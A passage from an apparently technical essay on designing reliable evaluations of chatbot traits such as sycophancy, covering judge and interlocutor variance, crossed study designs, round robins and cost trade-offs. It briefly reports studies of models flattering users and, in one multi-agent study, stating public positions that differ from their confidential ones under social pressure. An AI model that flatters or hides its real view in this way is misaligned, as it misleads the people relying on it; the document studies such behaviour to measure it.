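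Zhu and colleagues' second benchmark, MindEval, uses longer conversations. Each of the five models held ten-turn therapy sessions with a simulated patient in 50 scenarios, and all five models judged the sessions on a scale from 1 to 5. The study varied the target model, scenario, run and judge, but not the type of interlocutor. Applying the method used earlier for three models and three interlocutors to the published averages gives a variance of about 0.50 between models and 0.18 for the interaction of model and judge, so the ceiling for one judge is about 0.74. Without Qwen 2.5 7B, by far the weakest model, the ceiling falls to about 0.53. Estimates from five models and five judges are very uncertain, but they give no reason to think longer conversations solve the problem.

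### When the judge's share isn't about models

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* is the source of the AILuminate figures reported earlier, in which judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the interaction of judge and item for 16.7%. In that study, four models answered 36 prompts, and three AI judges decided whether each of the 141 usable responses was safe.

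These figures are shares of the uncertainty in the overall average for all the responses, so they don't show whether judges matter more than models. Because each item includes one model's response, any difference between models is counted as part of the differences between items. The analysis also leaves out the interaction between model and judge, and that interaction limits how reliable a ranking of models can be.

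The 43.8% matters for a different claim, such as whether the true rate of safe responses is above 95%. The judges rated 94% of the responses safe, so a regulator checking that threshold has to consider how strict they were. More data from one judge can mislead here. Messing had AI judges rescore comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the intervals narrowed as the data grew but stayed centred on that one judge's opinion.

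For AILuminate, Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings of the judge's instructions would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, but would take nine times as many judgements. Keeping three judges but using five wordings and repeating every judgement eight times would cut it by only another 5%, and would take 120 times as many judgements as one judge and one wording.

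### Rotating the judges

Zhu and colleagues propose a cheaper way to use several judges. The evaluator shuffles the scenarios and assigns the judges in turn, paying for only one judgement per conversation. With five judges and 50 scenarios, each judge scores ten conversations per model. Each judge's average harshness or favouritism towards a model has the same weight as it would if every judge scored every conversation.

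To test this, they repeatedly sampled five judgements per MT-Bench question from their data and counted how often each sample's top-ranked model differed from the full panel's.

| Use of five judgements per question | Wrong model ranked first |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
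| The judges take turns over five answers | 20% |

With 50 judgements per question, rotating judges picked the wrong model 0.2% of the time, but a single judge was still wrong about half the time. On MindEval, a single judge was wrong 20% of the time, and every method that used several judges always picked the right model.

This comparison counts only the cost of judging. Rotating judges over five answers requires generating five answers per question, while the full panel needs only one. The extra answers add little cost when they are short, but in a long conversational test, generating the conversations may cost more than judging them. Rotating judges across scenarios, with one conversation in each, avoids this extra cost.

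Rotation reduces the bias from a judge who is lenient only in certain scenarios, but doesn't remove it. A preference that all five judges share also goes undetected, because the full panel is the standard of comparison.

### Errors that judges share

Shared errors limit what any panel can achieve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families short questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

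k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6. On two of the three sets of questions, the best single judge was clearly more accurate than the whole panel.

Other studies give similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 judges were so correlated that most of the benefit came from the first three.

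These results are compatible with Anand's finding that the interaction variance falls in proportion to the number of judges, as the formula predicts. The formula describes disagreement between judges, while Kohli measured the mistakes they share. When all the judges misread a transcript in the same way, they agree, so a study of the judges alone can't detect the error.

How much shared judge errors matter depends on the claim. If all the judges misread a few difficult transcripts, the errors may largely cancel when an evaluator compares two models over hundreds of scenarios. But if the judges all prefer something that one model does more often, the resulting errors won't cancel. Length is a likely example. In Anand's study, it explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. If part of that is judge bias, the analysis treats the bias as a real difference between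 models, which raises Eρ².

Anand also compared judges with experts on SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability, or how consistently a panel reproduces its own ranking of the systems, from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking, measured by Kendall's τ, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### How many human raters?

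Human raters can reveal errors that AI judges share, but they aren't necessarily more consistent. On SummEval, the variance from the interaction of system and rater was 0.34 times the variance between systems for experts, and 0.07 to 0.13 times for AI judges. With unlimited articles, reliability would therefore reach at most about 0.75 with one expert and about 0.9 with one AI judge, and two experts would be enough for 0.8. In contrast, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found that two trained raters gave more reliable scores overall than seven AI models on 120 essays by students of Chinese. Those models date from 2022 to 2024, and SummEval is an old test of one narrow task, so neither result settles whether humans or AI judges rate conversations more consistently.

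Evaluators must also choose whether to have a few people rate many items or many people rate a few. Researchers commonly use three to five raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even five to ten are too few for many common measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on several sets of human ratings. For every set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell a better model from a slightly worse one on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

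The best division between items and raters depends on what the evaluator measures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that adding items helps most when testing whether a model matches the majority opinion, and adding raters when measuring the range of opinions, such as whether 10% or 40% of people find a reply unsafe.

Those simulations treated the ratings of each item as independent, but the same people rate many items, and a strict rater is strict throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their data sets, the same 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. On one measure, the average distance between a model's ratings and people's, detecting a fairly small difference took 1,000 ratings if the simulation ignored who gave them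 and 2,500 if it kept track of each rater.

In the second case, the best design had 100 raters per conversation and therefore only 25 conversations. That would be a poor plan for most conversational evaluations. The simulated models were predicting people's ratings, not holding the conversations. The worse model's extra errors were also spread at random across all the items, so neither model was weak on particular items. Real models are weaker in some scenarios than others, as the interactions between agent and scenario in EVA-Bench show, and only more scenarios can average out those differences.

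The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings per item. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), people compared recordings from text-to-speech systems for Indian languages. The ranking became stable with 100 to 200 raters, after which adding sentences mainly made the scores more precise. An evaluator with 200 transcripts could therefore get five ratings per transcript by having 50 people rate 20 each, instead of having five people rate all 200. Each person should rate equal numbers of transcripts from every model, so that a strict rater lowers all the models' scores alike.

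## Designing a study that separates the effects

Extra judges can make the scores of saved transcripts more reliable, but they can't show how a model would have behaved with a different user. Only conversations with other users can show that, so evaluators have to decide which users will talk to which models before they collect any data.

The table compares seven designs. As in the score model, m is the target model, u the interlocutor, s the scenario and o the occasion, and combined letters denote interactions.

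| Design | What it can estimate | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One interlocutor for all models | s, ms and, with repeats, o | u; also mu, which is mixed into m |
| A different interlocutor for each model | s and, with repeats, o | m, u and mu form a single lump. With several interlocutors per model, m separates but u and mu stay mixed |
| Models, interlocutors and scenarios fully crossed, with repeats | All eight components | Effects of the judge and the date, unless they are crossed too |
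| Partly crossed | The same components, less precisely, if shared interlocutors link the models | Anything peculiar to the missing combinations |
| Scripted user turns | m, s, ms and, with repeats, o | u, mu and every reaction a user would have had |
| One conversation's user turns replayed to another model | How two models respond to the same words, and how much the words matter | How the user would have reacted to the second model |
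| Round robin, in which models talk to each other | m, u and mu, plus two correlations between the roles | How the models behave with people |

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the first design. Five experts rated the realism of candidate simulators without knowing which model was which, and the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play every user. Choosing the most realistic simulator may reduce bias, but the results can't show whether the target models would have ranked in the same order with the runner-up as the simulator.

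In the second design, each model talks to a copy of itself. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had ten models debate decisions such as a promotion, with the same model on both sides. In one of the conditions that gave one agent a reason to please the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro's public position differed from its confidential one in 92% of turns, compared with 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. This could be because Gemini hides disagreement more readily or because its partner, also Gemini, presses harder. The main finding avoids this problem because it compares the same pairs with and without the social pressure, which raised the average rate of such differences from about 3% to about 40%.

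Even a very large crossed study can't separate every effect unless it repeats each combination of conditions. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, crossed 300 writers, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. That produced 14,400 scores, but only one per combination, so the four-way interaction can't be separated from random error.

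### Gaps in a crossed design

Real studies often have missing combinations. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined when simulated users treat an assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking what it thinks. Five models could play the user and four the assistant, giving 20 possible pairings. The researchers left out the four that paired a model with itself. They also dropped three with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user, because its hidden reasoning used up the length allowance and cut off most of its messages. Each of the other 13 pairings ran the same 1,800 combinations of user character, assistant style, assistant memory and scenario, for a total of 23,400 conversations.

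Describing the user as anxiously attached raised the share of messages that attributed a mind to the assistant by 13.4 percentage points on average. But the increase ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user, so a study with only one simulator could have found almost no effect or a very large one. Adding a neutral paragraph of similar length changed the share by less than a point, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. These scores show that simulators can play the same written character very differently, but they describe the user's behaviour, so they don't estimate σ²(mu) for the assistants.

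Missing combinations can also make simple averages misleading. Suppose four equally sycophantic models talk to each other but not to themselves, and model D, when it plays the user, raises its partner's sycophancy score by 15 points. D is the user in a third of the conversations for models A, B and C, so their averages rise by 5 points. D never talks to itself, so it looks 5 points less sycophantic than the others. A mixed model, which estimates all the effects together, can correct for this because it can estimate D's effect as a user from the other three models' conversations with D. It still can't show what would happen if D talked to itself.

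No analysis can repair a design that divides models and interlocutors into groups with no overlap. If models A and B talk only to users 1 and 2, while C and D talk only to users 3 and 4, any comparison of A with C relies on an assumption about the users. Hardy and colleagues warn that a Bayesian analysis will still produce an estimate, because its starting assumptions substitute for the missing data. Having several interlocutors talk to every model prevents this problem.

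### Scripted and replayed turns

With a script, every model receives the same user messages. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used scripts to test whether newer OpenAI models had lost the empathy that users valued in GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist designed 14 ten-turn scenarios, and each of three models went through every scenario five times.

Empathy scores were almost the same for all three models, from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10. The newest model, GPT-5-mini, was better than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). The statistical tests treat the 70 conversations per model as independent, but the conversations come from only 14 scenarios, so these differences are less certain to hold in new ones.

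Scripts also let evaluators compare models at each turn. In one scenario, a 17-year-old describes self-harm. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. With a live simulated user, the third message might have revealed more to one model than to the other, which would have made the scores much harder to compare.

A scripted user's messages, however, don't depend on the model's replies. If the model asks whether the user is safe and the next message is about school, the conversation stops making sense, and the model may treat it as a test. The model also gets no credit for calming the user, because the user is distressed in turn 7 whatever the model said in turn 6. Having several authors each write a script for every scenario would show how much the wording matters, but not how users would react.

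Replay uses messages from a real or simulated conversation with one model as the script for another. This can provide natural wording, but it favours neither model only if the evaluator does it in both directions. In the earlier example of the telepathic pet, a user who insisted only when corrected made model A look 20 points more sycophantic than model B. Replaying each conversation's user messages to the other model would give these scores:

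| | User messages from A's conversation | User messages from B's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 (live) | 20 (replayed) |
| Model B | 60 (replayed) | 30 (live) |

In each column, B is 10 points more sycophantic than A when both receive the same messages. The messages that A provoked add 30 points to either model's score. The live gap of 20 points is therefore a 30-point effect of the messages minus a 10-point difference between the models.

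The replayed scores call for some caution because model B accepted the claim at once, yet the user still demands to know why it won't believe them. One remedy is to copy the whole conversation, including model A's replies, and ask model B to write only the next reply. The history then makes sense, but B has to continue from replies it might never have written. Replay works best for the first few turns, before the conversations diverge.

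### When models talk to each other

In a round robin, every model talks to every other model, and each plays both roles. Psychologists analyse such data with the social relations model, which Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Tutorial*, explain step by step. It divides the score of one participant with one partner into four parts:

score = overall average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect

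In a sycophancy test, the actor effect is how sycophantic a model is with everybody. The partner effect is how much sycophancy a model draws out of everybody else. The relationship effect is how unusually sycophantic one model is with one partner. These effects correspond to m, u and mu. Separating the relationship effect from chance again requires repeat conversations.

Because each model plays both roles, the analysis can also estimate two correlations. Generalized reciprocity shows whether models that flatter also tend to receive flattery. Dyadic reciprocity shows whether a model that flatters one partner more than usual also receives more flattery than usual from that partner.

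Koster and colleagues illustrate the method with 33 employees of a technology company who named the colleagues they asked for advice. The variance was 0.33 for how many colleagues employees named and 1.03 for how many colleagues named them, and the variance for particular pairs was set at 1. Employees therefore differed much more in how often others sought their advice than in how often they sought advice. Dyadic reciprocity was high, at 0.73, so people who asked a colleague for advice usually gave that colleague advice too.

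A round robin between AI models can become large. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 16 models play 38 games against each other, against themselves and against fixed strategies, with five repeats of each combination and about 54,560 trials in total. Fixed strategies are useful opponents because their rules stay the same when companies update their models.

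*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measures something close to a partner effect by comparing a model's behavior with a given partner to its behavior with a copy of itself. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 did the most to make their partners more flattering late in a conversation. However, a model that already becomes very flattering with its own copy has little room to become more so with another partner. The social relations model avoids this problem by using the average over all partners as its baseline.

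Conversations between copies of the same model may also be a special case. In *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), two models, Luna and Gemini, held 480 debates in all four possible pairings. The gap between the debaters' opinions narrowed by 1.26 points when Luna debated itself and by 0.25 when Gemini did. It widened by 0.83 and 0.70 points in the two mixed pairings. If each model added its own fixed effect to any debate, the two same-model changes would add up to the same total as the two mixed ones. The totals are −1.51 and +1.53, so a model's effect depends on which model it is paired with. Evaluators who include same-model conversations should therefore give them a separate term in the analysis.

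Round robins suit claims about AI agents that will negotiate or work with each other. They are weaker evidence about how chatbots interact with the public, because every partner is an AI model.

### A protocol for one trait

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of six chatbots is least likely to endorse a user's false beliefs. The evaluator first has to decide what the claim will cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. In a conversational test, the claim can likewise cover only the users and scenarios tested or all similar ones. In this example, it covers adults who write in English about health, money or relationships, and each target model has its usual system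 prompt and settings.

The evaluator then chooses eight simulated users, the minimum suggested by the simulations from the 1970s. They should come from at least four developers and include a model trained on real users' messages. None should be one of the six target models, so that no chatbot gains or loses by talking to itself. Every simulator receives the same descriptions of users. A short pilot can identify simulators that slip into the assistant's role or produce cut-off messages, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did for Yan and colleagues. The evaluator should set the standards for rejecting a simulator before seeing the target models' scores, to avoid keeping only the simulators that produce the ranking the evaluator prefers.

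All six target models talk to all eight simulators in 12 scenarios, twice each:

6 models × 8 simulators × 12 scenarios × 2 runs = 1,152 conversations

The second run should use a reworded system prompt, so that the occasion component includes sensitivity to phrasing as well as chance. An evaluator would need to run each wording at least twice to separate the two.

As a check on the simulators, sixty people each talk to all six chatbots, which adds 360 conversations. They talk to the chatbots in random order, without knowing which is which, and discuss a different scenario each time so that earlier conversations don't serve as practice for later ones. Rotating the scenarios pairs each chatbot with each scenario equally often. For some traits, the human conversations have to be milder than the simulated ones. It would be unethical to recruit people in a manic episode to find out whether a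 chatbot encourages them, so claims about such users have to rely more on simulators and scripts.

Three judges from different developers score every transcript, with the names of the target model and interlocutor removed. People who took no part in the conversations also score a sample of the transcripts. Scoring everything three times is expensive, but it lets the evaluator estimate how much each judge favours or penalises particular models, and later tests can use fewer judgements. The evaluator should also save the model versions, dates and response identifiers, and include one target model with downloaded weights. Those weights stay fixed, so later changes in that model's scores can help reveal changes in the simulators or judges.

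### Estimating the components

The mean-square method used earlier works well for a complete table of scores. A linear mixed model also handles missing conversations. In Kishore's simulated data, the two methods agreed to three decimal places, and randomly deleting 3% of the ratings changed no component by more than 0.001. But conversations don't always go missing at random. If the most disturbing ones fail because a simulator refuses to continue, the remaining scores will make the target models look safer than they are.

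The main difficulty is still having too few interlocutors. Kishore recommends adding more conditions where this is easy, such as by using six to ten wordings of a prompt. When few are available, as with capable AI models, an evaluator can treat them as fixed effects and limit the claim to the ones tested.

A Bayesian analysis like the one by Hardy and colleagues can keep the interlocutor facet random and give a range of reliabilities instead of a single figure. With only three interlocutors, the range depends heavily on the prior, which is the researcher's starting assumption. Repeating the analysis with a different reasonable prior shows how much the result depends on that choice. If one prior gives a reliability of 0.8 and the other 0.6, the study needs more interlocutors.

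When the estimate of a variance component is negative, *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability* follows the usual practice of setting it to zero. In a decision study, this removes a source of error from the formula and can make a planned test look more reliable than it is. A cautious evaluator can repeat the calculation using the upper end of the component's confidence interval instead of zero.

Testing whether a component is zero also needs a special method, because a variance can't fall below zero. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, an ordinary likelihood-ratio test uses the wrong reference distribution here. For a single component, the correct p-value is half the ordinary one, so 0.08 becomes 0.04. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), which examined whether some AI agents influence their neighbours more than others, simulated the correct distribution with 10,000 draws. For the confidence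 intervals, the researchers generated 1,000 data sets from their fitted model and re-estimated the components in each.

With yes-or-no scores, whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. Suppose a persistent user doubles the odds that any model will endorse a false belief. A model that did so 5% of the time now does so 9.5% of the time, and a model at 50% rises to 67%. The user affects both models equally on the log-odds scale, so there is no interaction on that scale, but the increases of 4.5 and 17 percentage points show a large interaction on the percentage scale. The log-odds scale usually describes such data better, but a regulator with a limit of 1% needs the results converted back into percentages.

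NIST's guidance recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can work on the log-odds scale, as one promising approach. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes a comparison of 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed set of questions but not when the researchers generalized to all similar questions. For the broader claim, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did but required more assumptions.

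The same method separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems. On the table problems, they were more consistent on any single problem, but their success varied more from problem to problem. The benchmarks have no interlocutors, so an evaluator of conversational AI would have to add terms for u and mu.

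When repeat runs are expensive, statistical modelling can extract more information from a small number of them. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves for probabilities, to model how the chance of success varies across tasks. With five trials per task, its estimates closely followed reference results from 80 trials. But the method applies to one fixed AI system at a time, so it can't replace a comparison across interlocutors.

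### Spending 60 conversations

Suppose a study like this produced the following invented variance components, in squared points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 40 |
| Model × interlocutor | 20 |
| Model × scenario | 30 |
| Model × judge | 10 |
| Differences between individual conversations | 100 |

The last component describes what happened in the conversation, so extra judges don't reduce it. They all read the same transcript.

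The evaluator can afford 60 conversations per model. With one interlocutor, 60 scenarios and one judge, the relative error variance is

20/1 + 30/60 + 10/1 + 100/60 = 32.2

and the generalizability coefficient is 40 / (40 + 32.2) = 0.55. Further conversations of the same kind would hardly help, because the ceiling with one interlocutor and one judge is 0.57. With six interlocutors who each play the same ten scenarios, the error falls to

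20/6 + 30/10 + 10/1 + 100/60 = 18.0

and the coefficient rises to 0.69. Five judges reduce the error to 10.0, for a coefficient of 0.80. The table also shows two other designs and the minimum detectable difference between two models.

| Interlocutors | Scenarios | Judges | Error variance | Eρ² | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 32.2 | 0.55 | 15.7 points |
| 1 | 60 | 5 | 24.2 | 0.62 | 13.6 points |
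| 6 | 10, shared by all interlocutors | 1 | 18.0 | 0.69 | 11.8 points |
| 6 | 10, shared by all interlocutors | 5 | 10.0 | 0.80 | 8.8 points |
| 6 | 60, ten different ones per interlocutor | 5 | 7.5 | 0.84 | 7.6 points |

The last design is the most reliable because it uses six interlocutors without reducing the number of scenarios. Every model faces the same 60 combinations of interlocutor and scenario, so the comparison is fair. The design would make a poor G-study, because only one interlocutor plays each scenario and the effects of the two can't be separated. An evaluator can run a fully crossed study once to estimate the variance components, then use the cheaper design for routine tests.

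All this depends on the size of the interaction between model and interlocutor. If it were 2 instead of 20, one interlocutor with 60 scenarios and one judge would give 0.74, slightly better than the 0.73 from six interlocutors with ten shared scenarios. An evaluator who has never varied the interlocutor cannot tell which case applies.

### What crossing costs

A common objection to crossed designs is their size. A study with 16 models, eight interlocutors, 20 scenarios, three repeats and five judges needs 7,680 conversations and 38,400 judgements to measure a single trait.

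An evaluator can often cross the facets without holding more conversations. Bloom's published comparison used 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, all with Claude Opus 4.1 as the interlocutor. The same number would be enough to pair each of six interlocutors with each of 25 scenarios twice. With the invented components above, even 12 conversations per model, two with each of six interlocutors and all in different scenarios, would give a coefficient of 0.62 with one judge. That is higher than the coefficient from 60 conversations with one interlocutor.

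The cost of judges depends on how the evaluator uses them. *When No Benchmark Exists* reports that an average SimpleAudit run used 422,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. The target model accounted for 48%, the auditor for 34% and the judge for 18%. If one conversation with one judgement costs 100 units, the conversation itself costs 82 and the judgement 18. The budget for 60 conversations per model is then

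One judge: 60 × (82 + 18) = 6,000 units

Five judges for every transcript: 60 × (82 + 5 × 18) = 10,320 units

Using five judges instead of one costs 72% more and raises the coefficient from 0.69 to 0.80. Spending the same money on more conversations would pay for 17 scenarios with each interlocutor, but with one judge the coefficient would reach only 0.71.

The option that uses the fewest units is to have the five judges take turns, as Zhu and colleagues propose. Each judge scores 12 of a model's 60 conversations, two with each interlocutor, and the total stays at 6,000 units. With these components, the coefficient is still 0.80. In practice it would be a little lower, because judges also disagree about individual transcripts.

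Token counts are only a rough guide to cost, because companies charge different prices for input and output, and less for cached input. Token use also depends on the tool. Petri used 717,000 tokens per run on the same scenarios, 65% of them for the auditor. Replacing SimpleAudit's local auditor and judge with GPT-5 multiplied its token use by about 1.8. Using several interlocutors therefore adds little to the cost if their prices are similar, but one expensive interlocutor can add a lot.

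SimpleAudit kept its set of eight scenarios fixed because comparing many such sets would have exceeded the computing budget. But it gives each scenario a severity level before averaging. Analysing those levels separately would require no new conversations and would give an imprecise estimate of how much the models' ranking depends on the scenario.

The objection is more convincing when each conversation is expensive, as with long tasks for AI agents or sessions with paid participants. Even then, an evaluator can leave out some combinations, as long as enough shared interlocutors connect the models.

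### Chosen simulators and real users

Six or eight simulators chosen for a study aren't a random sample of users. Adding simulators brings the average result closer to the average over all similar simulators, which may be far from the average over people.

Liu and colleagues found that real users express sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when brainstorming brand names. UserLM, the most realistic simulator overall in their comparison, didn't reproduce this difference. A study with such simulators could underestimate how much a user's behaviour depends on the scenario, and the error wouldn't be visible in its variance components.

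A study can treat the simulators as fixed and report each model's score with each one. If one model scores best with all eight, that is useful evidence that it is better, though simulators that behave alike may all bias the comparison in the same direction.

For a claim about people, the evaluator needs conversations with people, and these are statistically more efficient than they may seem. Every new participant is also a new interlocutor. If 60 people each have one conversation with every model, all in different scenarios, and five judges take turns, the invented components give an error variance of

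20/60 + 30/60 + 10/5 + 100/60 = 4.5

and a coefficient of 0.90. People may well differ more than simulators do. But even if the interaction between model and person were 80 instead of 20, the coefficient would be 0.88.

Paid volunteers aren't a random sample of a chatbot's users either, but an evaluator can at least recruit them from a defined population and compare their ages, languages and experience with those of the users. The evaluator can then use simulators for tests that would be impractical with people, such as covering hundreds of scenarios or retesting each new version. If people and simulators produce similar gaps between the same models, the evaluator has some reason to trust the simulators in similar scenarios. If model A scores 10 points above model B with simulators but 5 points below it with people, and the difference is too large to be chance, the evaluator should base the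 claim about users on the results from people.
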